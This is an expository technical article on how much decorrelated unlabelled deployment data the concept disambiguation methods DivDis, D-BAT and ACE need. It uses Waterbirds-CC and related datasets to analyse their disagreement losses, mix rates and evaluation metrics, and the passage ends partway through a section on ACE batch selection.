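# How much decorrelated deployment data concept disambiguation methods need

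## The problem and the fraction that experiments vary

A classifier assigns a label to an input, and machine learning builds one by fitting a model to examples that people have already labelled. When two features always occur together in those examples, the labels fit both equally well and don't show which one the labellers meant. Concept disambiguation methods are training procedures that use a second pool of data, unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, to learn several interpretations of the labels at once, so that someone can then pick the intended one. The main methods are DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2022, and ACE, from 2025. All three need the second pool to contain inputs where one feature appears without the other, but how many they need is much less settled. The number matters in any setting that changes gradually, because such inputs will be rare at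 first.

Much of this research uses the Waterbirds dataset as its example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbirds include gulls, pelicans and mallards, and the backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

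Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the paper that introduced DivDis, made the problem harder by deleting the exceptions. In their version, Waterbirds-CC (the letters stand for complete correlation), every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land. (Their appendix lists the group sizes of the original data with the two kinds of bird swapped, so the 56 images appear there as landbirds on water.)

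The *source data* are the labelled training images, and the *target data* are the unlabelled images from deployment or from the test distribution. A *concept* is a rule that assigns a label to every input. Two concepts matter in Waterbirds-CC, "contains a waterbird" and "has a water background". The data have a *complete spurious correlation* when the intended concept and another concept assign the same label to every source input. The *shortcut* is the unintended concept that ordinary training tends to learn because it is easier, which in Waterbirds-CC is the background.

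### Why the source labels leave the question open

Two labellers, one looking only at the birds and the other only at the backgrounds, would give the source images of Waterbirds-CC exactly the same labels. A training procedure would therefore have identical input in both cases, so it could not return a bird classifier for one labeller and a background classifier for the other. Collecting more source images of the same kind would not help, because the two labellers would agree on those as well.

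Lee and colleagues make this argument using the set of near-optimal functions, those whose expected error on the source distribution is at most some small ε. Any two functions in the set make nearly identical predictions on source data, including held-out data, so a source validation set cannot separate them either. Under a complete spurious correlation, the set contains both the bird rule and the background rule even at ε = 0.

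This condition is called *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. Which predictor the pipeline returns then depends on choices unrelated to the task. In their experiments, changing only a pipeline's random seed produced predictors that behaved differently under stress tests.

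D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best possible predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the image does not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would do worse on the training distribution. In Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, the bird is visible in every picture, so at least in principle a perfect bird classifier loses no accuracy on the source data. The difficulty is that the source data give no reason to choose it over other classifiers that do equally well.

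Unlabelled target images supply some of the missing information. Suppose one shows a landbird in front of a lake. The bird rule and the background rule label it differently, and a method that compares candidate rules on the target data can detect this without knowing the true label. A *decorrelating input* is an input on which the competing concepts give different labels.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, gave a simpler example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and the source data contain only a zero over a zero or a one over a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero also works as a feature for the task, as do hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled data contain many images of a zero over a one, the useful split is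 between top and bottom. If they contain digits whose left and right halves do not match, the useful split is between other features. So the unlabelled data determine which candidate concepts a method could separate.

Unlabelled decorrelating images do not determine whether the labellers intended bird or background. A labeller who meant bird and one who meant background would leave the same source labels and the same unlabelled target images. Anything computed from these alone is therefore the same for both, however many decorrelating images there are. Choosing between bird and background requires more information, such as a label for an image of a landbird in front of a lake, or a person's knowledge of what the task was about.

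### Diversify, then disambiguate

Because of this limit, the methods work in two stages, which Lee and colleagues named *diversify* and *disambiguate*. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels whose source images show cows on grass and camels on sand.

In the diversify stage, the method trains several classifiers, usually two, called *heads*. In DivDis the heads are small output layers on top of one shared network, while D-BAT trains separate models one after another. Each head has to fit the source labels. A second part of the training objective, the *disagreement loss*, pushes the heads to differ on the target data. The methods differ mainly in the formula for this loss, which matters a great deal when decorrelating inputs are rare. If this works, one head classifies the animal and the other classifies the background, so they disagree on a cow in the desert.

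Lee and colleagues describe three ways to pick a head in the disambiguate stage. The first is to ask a person to label the target inputs on which the heads disagree most. The second is to label a random sample of target inputs, which is less efficient because the heads will agree on many of them. The third needs no target labels. A person looks at heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on, and keeps the head that relies on the right regions.

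Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, regard the diversify stage as the critical one. This seems right, because if neither head has learned to recognise birds, labelling in the second stage cannot select one that does. They therefore assumed an oracle that always picks the best available head. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, likewise used test labels to match heads to concepts. The accuracy figures in both papers thus measure how well the first stage worked, and a user who has to choose a head without an oracle or test labels could get lower accuracy.

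### The mix rate

The quantity that decides how much the diversify stage has to work with is the fraction of target inputs that are decorrelating. Daniels and colleagues call it the *mix rate*, r. For two concepts C₁ and C₂ it is the probability that they disagree on an input x drawn from the target distribution:

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim \text{target}}[C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)]$$

With more than two concepts, an input counts as soon as any two of them disagree.

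If 900 of 1,000 unlabelled target images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the other 100 show a bird on the wrong background, the mix rate r is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by almost four to one in the Waterbirds target data, so Daniels and colleagues include about four landbirds on water for each waterbird on land, and they keep that ratio when they vary the mix rate. The 100 decorrelating images would therefore be about 80 landbirds on water and 20 waterbirds on land. At r = 0.01 there would be 10 decorrelating images, perhaps eight landbirds and two waterbirds.

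The usual Waterbirds-CC experiment is far from these numbers. Lee and colleagues used the original validation set as their target data, and its designers split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that this set has 1,199 images, so roughly 600 of them are decorrelating and r is 0.5. Success there shows that the methods can work when half of the target images help distinguish the concepts. Daniels and colleagues tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the lowest rate in their main comparison is still one image in ten.

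The value of r depends on the pair of concepts as well as the set of images. The same 1,000 pictures could have r = 0.1 for bird against background and a quite different value for bird against overall brightness. Nobody can compute r from unlabelled data alone, because counting disagreements between two concepts requires knowing the value of both for each image. Experimenters know r because they assembled the target set themselves, but a user in deployment has to guess. In ACE, the user enters this guess as a *mix rate lower bound*, the smallest fraction of target inputs that they assume to be decorrelating. The names "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" in Daniels and colleagues' results refer to this setting, not the true mix rate.

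Other papers measure the same quantity, or one that sounds like it, on different scales. Benoit and colleagues use the *spurious ratio*, the fraction of inputs on which the shortcut agrees with the intended concept. For two concepts, the spurious ratio is 1 − r, so a spurious ratio of 0.9 is a mix rate of 0.1. They apply the term to any dataset (source, target or test), but in their experiments they vary the spurious ratio of the unlabelled target data.

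Lee and colleagues vary a different quantity, the *mix ratio*, which describes the labelled source data. Each image in their experiment joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. At a mix ratio of 0, the digit and the vehicle are completely correlated in the source data. At 1, the source data follow the distribution of the target set, where digit and vehicle are unrelated. The target set stays the same, with about half of its images decorrelating. Their plot of accuracy against mix ratio therefore shows the effect of labelled exceptions in training, not the effect of making decorrelating target images scarce. All three papers use the letter r, which makes the quantities easier to confuse.

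| Measure | Data it describes | Concepts always agree | Concepts unrelated, classes balanced | Concepts always disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix rate (Daniels and colleagues) | Unlabelled target data | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spurious ratio (Benoit and colleagues) | Any dataset; varied for the target data | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mix ratio (Lee and colleagues) | Labelled source data | 0 | 1 | Outside the scale |

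Some researchers give the correlation between the concepts instead of r. If each concept divides the target inputs in half, the correlation coefficient is 1 − 2r, so r = 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. When classes are imbalanced, as the bird classes are in Waterbirds, the formula is only a rough approximation.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Average accuracy on the target data, the obvious way to score a classifier, is close to useless for this problem when decorrelating inputs are rare. A classifier that has learned only the background is right on every image where bird and background match and wrong on every image where they do not, so its average accuracy is 1 − r. In the example of 1,000 images, it gets 900 right and scores 90%. At r = 0.01, it scores 99%.

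A bird classifier that makes mistakes on 5% of images regardless of background scores 95% at every mix rate. Its average accuracy is higher than the shortcut's at r = 0.1, equal at r = 0.05, and lower at r = 0.01. Tuning a method by average accuracy on target data where decorrelating inputs are rare could therefore select for the shortcut.

The same problem affects published Waterbirds averages. The test set has evenly split backgrounds, but many papers do not report plain accuracy on it. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the convention of computing test accuracy for each combination of bird and background, then taking an average weighted by each group's share of the training data. About 5% of the original training images are decorrelating, so the result is an average at r = 0.05, where a classifier that used only the background would score 95%. In *Distributionally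 Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), one ordinarily trained classifier scored 98.08% with the training proportions and 88.09% with all four groups weighted equally. Its accuracy on the worst group was 70.65%.

One remedy is to test on a *balanced test set*, in which half of the images are decorrelating whatever the mix rate of the target data. A pure shortcut classifier then scores 50%, the same as guessing. Benoit and colleagues tested this way on their images of digits and vehicles, so they could compare runs at different mix rates on one scale. They expected accuracy to fall to 50% as the mix rate approaches 0, because the two concepts then agree on the target data too and nothing distinguishes them.

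Another remedy is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut feature the classifier handles worst. Waterbirds has four such groups. A pure background classifier scores 0% because it gets every landbird on water wrong. For ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues report 60.5% average accuracy and 7.0% worst-group accuracy, close to what the pure shortcut would give on balanced data (50% and 0%). DivDis reached 87.6% on average and 82.4% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues had found a smaller gap on the original Waterbirds, where the source data still contain some exceptions, with 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

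Worst-group accuracy remains a standard measure, but a good score on one collection of waterbirds on land, for example, may not carry over to another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it next to average accuracy, and also tests what happens when the make-up of the smallest groups changes, for instance when different species appear in them. The worst-group accuracy of one competing method, PDE, dropped by about 34.7% under such a shift.

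Daniels and colleagues add a measure that suits the diversify stage better, *accuracy for both concepts*, which scores one head against the bird labels and the other against the background labels. Before the disambiguate stage, either concept could be the intended one, so a method that finds the bird but learns only a muddled version of the background has only partly succeeded. This measure also needs a suitable test set. If both heads learn the background, one scores 100% and the other 1 − r, for a mean of 1 − r/2. On images with the same mix as the target data, that mean is 95% at r = 0.1 and 99.5% at r = 0.01, while on a balanced test set it is 75%.

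Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough images in each group. A sample of 1,000 target images at r = 0.01 might contain two waterbirds on land, so measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. An experimenter can avoid this by building a larger balanced test set with labels for both bird and background. Someone who has only the deployment data would have to find and label the rare images first.

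## What each disagreement loss assumes about the target data

In DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, training minimises the classification loss on the source data (the source term) plus the disagreement loss times a user-chosen weight. On Waterbirds-CC, the source term is just as low when both heads classify by background as when one uses the background and the other uses the bird. Only the disagreement loss, or the network's tendency to learn some rules before others, can therefore favour one head per concept.

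Each disagreement loss is lowest for a particular pattern of disagreement between the heads. If the bird rule and the background rule disagree in some other pattern on the target data, training can lower the loss by moving the heads away from those rules. DivDis and D-BAT have this problem when decorrelating inputs are rare, and so does ACE if the user sets the mix rate lower bound too high.

### DivDis: independent predictions

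Let $P_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that head $i$ gives to label $y$ (0 or 1) on input $x$. From a batch of target inputs, DivDis estimates how often each head predicts each label, $p(\hat y_1)$ and $p(\hat y_2)$, and how often each of the four combinations of predictions occurs, $p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)$. Its disagreement loss for two heads is

$$\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\otimes p(\hat y_2)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1,2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

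$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The product $p(\hat y_1)\otimes p(\hat y_2)$ is the distribution over pairs of predictions that two independent heads with the same label frequencies would produce. The first divergence is therefore the *mutual information* between the heads, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts.

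A more obvious loss would reward the heads for disagreeing as often as possible. Lee and colleagues rejected it because it allows what they call an adversary, a second head that outputs the opposite of the first on every target input. The two heads would disagree completely while relying on the same feature, so the second would add no information. Minimizing mutual information rules this out, since a head that always gives the opposite answer is perfectly predictable from the other.

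Mutual information has a trivial minimum. A head that fits the source labels but calls every target image a landbird is independent of any other head. Lee and colleagues prevent this with the second part of the loss, which penalises each head whose label frequencies on the target data differ from $p(y)$. The user supplies $p(y)$, which is usually the label distribution of the source data.

This also assumes that both concepts have about the same label frequencies. According to Daniels and colleagues, 79% of the images in the usual Waterbirds target data show landbirds, but only 50% have land backgrounds. If a user sets $p(y)$ to 79% and 21%, a perfect background head incurs a penalty of about 0.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) before weighting. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis was not very sensitive to the choice of $p(y)$, so this may not matter much in practice.

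Neither part of the loss depends on which inputs the heads disagree on. Both use only frequencies over the whole batch, so 30 disagreements on landbirds over water count the same as 30 on ordinary landbirds in a forest, as long as the frequencies are equal.

### D-BAT: disagreement on every input

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), whose loss does look at each target input separately:

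$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\big[-\ln\big(P_1(0 \mid x)\,P_2(1 \mid x) + P_1(1 \mid x)\,P_2(0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two heads give different labels if each draws its label independently from its own probabilities. When the heads give 99% to opposite labels, this probability is 0.98 and the loss on that input is 0.02. When both give 99% to the same label, the probability is 0.02 and the loss is 3.9. When both give 50% to each label, the loss is 0.69. The loss therefore penalizes confident agreement heavily, and by the same amount whether or not the bird and background in the image match.

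The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues wanted to bound a first model's error on unlabeled target data. If some model fits both the source and target data, that error is at most the first model's greatest possible disagreement, on the target data, with another model that fits the source data. So they look for the model that disagrees most with the first while still fitting the source labels. The original argument strictly requires this fit. To make training practical, they relaxed the requirement into a sum, with the disagreement loss multiplied by a weight α.

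Training both models at once was unstable, so D-BAT trains the first model in the ordinary way, keeps it fixed, and trains the second to disagree with it. This works well when the first model learns a single shortcut. Daniels and colleagues point out that if neither concept is much easier to learn than the other, the first model may learn a mixture of the two. Suppose it follows the bird on half of the decorrelating images and the background on the other half. A second model that disagrees with it on all of these images does the reverse, so each model is right about the bird on only 50% of them.

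Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT can learn the alternative feature in a simplified setting. Two binary features, such as colour and shape, both match the label in the source data, and the target distribution is uniform over combinations that never occur in the source data. If the first model uses only colour, the second model then uses only shape. In discussing the theorem, they suggest more broadly that D-BAT should work as long as the target data contain features in varied combinations. But the theorem assumes target data that lie wholly outside the source data, so it gives no guarantee for a target pool made mostly of familiar inputs.

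### ACE: disagreement on a chosen few

ACE applies its disagreement loss to only some of the target inputs. With two heads there are two ways to disagree, which Daniels and colleagues call *disagreement groups*: (0,1), where head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1, and (1,0), the reverse. For each group $g$ the user's settings give a lower bound $\bar r_g$ on the fraction of target inputs that belong to it. By default, ACE splits the overall mix rate lower bound equally between the groups. With $N$ target inputs, $k_g = \lfloor N \bar r_g \rfloor$ is the number that ACE selects for group $g$, and the loss is

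$$\sum_{g} \frac{\lambda_g}{k_g} \sum_{x \in \mathrm{TopK}_g} \big[-\ln P_1(c_1^g \mid x) - \ln P_2(c_2^g \mid x)\big]$$

Here $(c_1^g, c_2^g)$ are the two labels that define the group, $\lambda_g$ is a weight, and $\mathrm{TopK}_g$ contains the $k_g$ inputs to which the current heads assign the highest probability of belonging to the group. The method assigns the group's labels to these inputs as *pseudo-labels* and trains on them as if they were correct.

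Each update in the image experiments uses 32 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images. Both heads classify every image, and the source images contribute the ordinary classification loss. ACE then computes two scores for each target image, one per group, by multiplying the probabilities that the two heads give to that group's labels.

Suppose label 1 means "waterbird" or "water", and a target image shows a landbird in front of a lake. Early in training, head 1 might give label 1 a probability of 0.45 and head 2 might give it 0.70. The image's score for group (0,1) is then 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385, and its score for (1,0) is 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. If the heads give label 1 probabilities of 0.05 and 0.08 for a landbird in a forest, that image's scores are only 0.076 and 0.046.

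Next, ACE ranks the 64 images separately for each group. An overall lower bound of 0.1 gives each group a bound of 0.05, so $k_g$ is 64 × 0.05 rounded down, or 3. It would round down to 0 if the overall bound were below about 0.03. If the lake image is among the top three for (0,1), it adds −ln 0.55 − ln 0.70 = 0.95 to that group's sum. If the forest image is in neither group's top three, it adds nothing.

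The last step is an ordinary gradient update with the selection held fixed, because choosing the top three is not differentiable. The update lowers head 1's probability of label 1 on the lake image and raises head 2's. It also adjusts both heads to fit the source labels. Selection then starts again on a new batch. If images like the lake image are consistently selected for group (0,1), and waterbirds on land for group (1,0), head 1 becomes a bird classifier and head 2 a background classifier.

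The procedure does not check that the selected images are decorrelating. A blurry picture for which both heads output 0.5 scores 0.25 in both groups, so it ranks above a landbird on a lake for which the heads output 0.8 and 0.9 (a score of 0.18). ACE amplifies the heads' initial disagreement, so it depends on the heads initially disagreeing on roughly the right images. Daniels and colleagues reduce this risk by raising the lower bound gradually from 0 to its final value, so that the first updates use only the clearest cases.

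### When the true concepts have the lowest loss

Minimizing a loss is unlikely to find the true concepts reliably if some other pair of heads has a lower loss. Daniels and colleagues formalize this as *proper scoring*, where a disagreement loss is proper if no pair of heads has a lower loss than the true pair of concepts. They prove one proposition for each loss, all for two concepts.

The DivDis loss is proper if and only if the concepts are statistically independent on the target data. Mutual information is never negative, and some pairs of heads bring it to zero, so the true pair minimizes it only if its own mutual information is zero. This proof leaves out the label-frequency term, which can only add a further condition. The D-BAT loss reaches zero only when the heads disagree with certainty on every target input, which the true pair does only at r = 1.

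ACE's loss is proper if and only if each group's lower bound is at or below the true rate for that group. Heads that match the true concepts rank each group's members at the top. If a group has at least $k_g$ members, every pseudo-label is correct and the loss is zero. If it has fewer, the selection must include inputs from outside the group, and the loss penalises the true concepts for labelling those inputs correctly.

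The size of the problem for DivDis is easy to work out when the labels are balanced. The true pair produces each of the two agreeing combinations with probability (1 − r)/2 and each of the two disagreeing ones with probability r/2. The entropy of this table is ln 2 + H(r), where

$$H(r) = -r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Each concept by itself has entropy ln 2. Mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint one, so for the true pair it is

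$$\ln 2 + \ln 2 - \big(\ln 2 + H(r)\big) = \ln 2 - H(r)$$

The table below lists this value at several mix rates, next to the D-BAT and ACE losses for the same pair. For D-BAT and ACE, the calculation assumes that each head assigns 99% probability to the label its concept implies, and that the two directions of disagreement are equally common. All weights are 1. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

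| Mix rate | DivDis mutual information (nats) | D-BAT loss | ACE loss, lower bound 0.1 | ACE loss, lower bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.88 | 8.31 | 9.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At r = 0.1, the true pair disagrees on 100 of 1,000 target images, but two independent heads with balanced labels would disagree on 500. Training can therefore lower the DivDis loss by making the heads disagree on 400 of the 900 images where bird and background match. At r = 0.01, they would disagree on 490 of the 990 matching images. At least one head is then wrong on nearly half of the matching images, so the two heads no longer classify bird and background separately. Above r = 0.5, the heads instead have to agree on some images where the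 concepts differ to minimize the loss.

D-BAT has the same problem at every mix rate below 1, and the problem is more severe because D-BAT's loss is lowest when the heads disagree on all 900 of those images. ACE avoids the problem only when the true mix rate is at least its assumed lower bound. If the bound is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.1, the concepts agree on four out of five pseudo-labelled images.

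These calculations leave out the source term, which counteracts the disagreement loss. Waterbirds on water in the target data look much like those in the source data, so a head that mislabels the target images will tend to mislabel the source images too, which the source term penalizes. How well this keeps the heads on the true concepts depends on the weight of the disagreement loss and the flexibility of the network. The propositions therefore show where a loss pulls the heads away from the true concepts, but not how far they will move.

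### Unequal label frequencies

The independence point is at r = 0.5 only if at least one of the concepts divides the target data in half. In general, if concept 1 gives label 0 to a fraction a of the target inputs and concept 2 gives it to a fraction b, the concepts are independent when

$$r = a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

Waterbirds is unbalanced in its birds but not, in the usual target data, in its backgrounds. With a = 0.79 and b = 0.50 the formula still gives 0.50. The other two realistic datasets that Daniels and colleagues used behave quite differently. In CelebA-CC, a set of face photographs, the intended concept is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. In Multi-NLI-CC-Binary, the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of negation words. Changing the mix rate of these datasets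 also changes their label frequencies, and so the independence point moves with it:

| Target mix rate | Independence point, CelebA-CC | Independence point, Multi-NLI-CC-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

DivDis meets its condition where the two mix rates in a row are equal, at 0.75 for CelebA-CC and 0.50 for Multi-NLI-CC-Binary. In the last row (r = 1), the two concepts are close to independent even though they disagree on every input. This is because about 98% of the decorrelating faces are dark-haired women and the other 2% are blond men. Almost every image therefore has the same pair of labels, and the mutual information between the labels is only about 0.1 nats, compared with 0.69 if they were balanced.

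A similar effect helps DivDis at low mix rates on the sentence data. At r = 0.1, the independence point is 0.21, and the group frequencies imply a mutual information of about 0.11 nats for the true pair, less than a third of the balanced figure. On CelebA-CC at the same mix rate, the gap is 0.30, close to the balanced case. The mix rate alone therefore does not determine how badly DivDis should do.

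Unequal groups cause a separate problem for ACE because its condition applies to each group as well as to the total. On CelebA-CC at r = 0.1, an overall lower bound of 0.1 holds for the total, but the default split assumes that 5% of the target images are blond men, when the true figure is 0.2%. Even at r = 1, the true figure would be only 2%, so default ACE with this bound violates the condition at every mix rate.

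Daniels and colleagues handle this with a *group-aggregated* loss, which they used for all three unbalanced datasets. It ranks all image-group pairs together and selects the highest-scoring ones, up to the total that the overall bound implies, so nearly all of the selected faces can be dark-haired women. By the same reasoning as in the original proof, the true pair has zero loss whenever the overall bound is at or below the true mix rate.

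### Why a proper loss is not enough

Proper scoring means that no pair of heads scores better than the true pair, but other pairs may tie with it. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training, with no disagreement loss, is proper. Under ordinary training, two copies of the background rule score as well as the true pair. Setting ACE's lower bound to 0 has the same effect, since it satisfies the condition on any target data but no longer requires the heads to disagree.

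A nonzero lower bound can be met even if the second head doesn't follow the bird on every image. If r = 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, the loss reaches zero once the heads differ on 100 of 1,000 target images. The second head could follow the bird on those 100 and the background on the other 400 decorrelating images. This is a reason to prefer the highest bound that still holds.

The group-aggregated loss fails to penalize another kind of wrong answer. Suppose head 1 predicts label 1 if the image contains a waterbird *or* a water background, and head 2 predicts label 1 only if it contains a waterbird *and* a water background. These rules fit every source label in Waterbirds-CC. They also disagree on every decorrelating image, always in the direction (1,0), so their aggregated loss is zero. Neither rule classifies images by bird alone, and each would have 75% accuracy on bird labels in a test set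 with equal numbers of all four groups. The default version of ACE excludes this pair because it requires some disagreement in both directions.

Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for a set of N target inputs, there are 2N − 1 labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none matches the true labels on more than half. They construct these labellings from a Hadamard code, a set of binary strings in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. With four inputs whose true labels are 0000, the seven labellings are 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. A method that trained seven heads could therefore fully satisfy the disagreement requirement without any head doing better than guessing.

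These methods work in practice because networks do not learn arbitrary labellings. Benoit and colleagues conclude that diversification depends on a network that already favours the kind of feature the user wants. Daniels and colleagues make a related claim about ACE. Training on hard pseudo-labels pushes each head towards confident predictions, which moves its decision boundary into regions with little data. If human concepts tend to have such gaps between their classes, as the concept of a bird presumably does, the boundary is more likely to fall between two concepts than to cut through one.

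DivDis has no such pressure. A head that gives every target image a probability of 0.5 is independent of all other heads, and with balanced $p(y)$ it also satisfies the label-frequency term. However, ACE's advantage here rests on an assumption about concepts rather than a proof, and Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features among the method's fundamental limitations.

### A two-dimensional example

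The trade-off between the source term and the disagreement loss is easiest to see when each head is a line. Benoit and colleagues use points in a square, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. The true label is 1 on the right half of the square, and the shortcut assigns label 1 to the bottom half. The source data come only from the top-left quadrant, where both rules give 0, and the bottom-right, where both give 1. Points in the other two quadrants, where the rules disagree, are decorrelating.

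Benoit and colleagues compare D-BAT with a sequential version of DivDis, which they wrote to differ from D-BAT only in its loss. Each classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre. The first head is assumed to have learned the shortcut, so its boundary is horizontal, while the true boundary is vertical. The table gives the second head that each method finds, according to Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 1.

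| Target data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious ratio 0 (mix rate 1) | True boundary | Diagonal boundary, halfway between shortcut and truth |
| Spurious ratio 0.5 (mix rate 0.5) | The shortcut with its labels reversed | True boundary |

At a mix rate of 1, all target points are in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. D-BAT's second head has to disagree with the shortcut on all of them, and only the vertical line does this while fitting the source labels. Sequential DivDis needs disagreement on exactly half of them. The diagonal line achieves this by cutting both quadrants in two, and it also fits the source labels, but it labels half of the decorrelating points wrongly.

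At a mix rate of 0.5, the target points cover all four quadrants evenly. The vertical line now disagrees with the shortcut on half of the points, as sequential DivDis requires. But half of the target points also lie in the same quadrants as the source data, and D-BAT's loss is infinite if the second head agrees with the first with complete certainty on any target point. The only line that avoids this is the shortcut with its labels swapped, which gets every source label wrong.

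Between these two cases the DivDis boundary turns smoothly. In terms of the mix rate, its angle from the shortcut's boundary is

$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\left(\frac{2r-1}{r}\right), \qquad 0.5 \le r \le 1$$

which is 45° at r = 1, about 56° at r = 0.75 and 90° at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75, a third of the decorrelating points are still on the wrong side. The theory for D-BAT has a sudden jump instead, since a single target region that overlaps the source data makes the loss infinite. That depends on the proof's assumption that heads give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers on 500 source points and 5,000 target points, the D-BAT boundary turned gradually too, and ended in the same place.

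Small neural networks gave similar results. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified some of the source data, while sequential DivDis did not. There is no proof for the standard version of DivDis, which trains both heads together, but in the experiments it found the true boundary at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed it at 1.

Proposition 1 doesn't cover mix rates below 0.5, so it leaves out rare decorrelating inputs, but the geometry still applies to them. Every line that fits the source data perfectly lies between the shortcut's boundary and the true one. Of these lines, the true boundary disagrees with the shortcut most often, on a fraction r of the target points. At r = 0.1, sequential DivDis can't reach the disagreement of 0.5 it needs without mislabelling source points, and the true boundary is the closest it can get without mislabelling any. If both methods were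 strictly required to fit the source data, as in the original argument for D-BAT, they would find the true boundary at r = 0.1 or any lower rate above zero.

In this example, a low mix rate does harm only when the weight on the disagreement loss is large enough to outweigh errors on the source data. That may be why D-BAT works best with small weights. Daniels and colleagues tuned the weight to between 0.01 and 0.3, depending on the dataset, and report that D-BAT's developers used values from 0.0001 to 0.01.

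A large network is more flexible than a line, so it can reverse its labels on ordinary target images and still label the source images correctly, provided it can tell the two pools apart. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of D-BAT, which fails to produce diverse features when distinguishing source from target data is easier than learning those features. For example, if the target images came from a new camera or a different season, the second head could satisfy the disagreement loss by detecting that change, without learning anything about birds.

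## How rarity limits what unlabelled inputs can show

A target pool of 10,000 images at r = 0.01 and a pool of 1,000 at r = 0.1 each contain about 100 decorrelating images. The loss calculations above still differ for the two pools because they depend only on the fraction of decorrelating images. Adding more images at the same r gives DivDis and D-BAT more evidence, but their losses stay just as misleading.

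The number still matters because a method cannot learn from images missing from the pool. At r = 0, the argument about the two labellers applies to both the source and target data, so no amount of target data can separate the bird rule from the background rule.

A small pool can end up in the same position by chance. If the N target inputs are independent draws, the probability that none of them is decorrelating is $(1-r)^N$. For a 95% chance of at least one, the pool needs

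$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

inputs, or roughly 3/r. This is 29 inputs at r = 0.1, 299 at r = 0.01 and 2,995 at r = 0.001. A pool of 1,000 images at r = 0.001 has a 37% chance of containing no decorrelating image at all, and in that case every method is as helpless as it would be at r = 0.

One decorrelating image is a minimal requirement. A 95% chance of seeing at least ten takes about 1,570 images at r = 0.01. The rarer direction of disagreement also takes more images to appear. Waterbirds on land make up about a fifth of the decorrelating images in Waterbirds, so at r = 0.01 a 95% chance of seeing one takes 1,497 images. In CelebA-CC, where blond men are about 2% of the decorrelating faces, the same chance of seeing a blond man takes about 15,000 images. These figures assume independent draws, but ten photographs of the same landbird at the same lake provide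 little more evidence than one.

### Selection within a batch

Each ACE update uses only 64 target images from the pool. At r = 0.01, an average of 0.64 of these are decorrelating. About 53% of batches contain no decorrelating images, 34% contain one and 13% contain more. At r = 0.001, 94% contain none.

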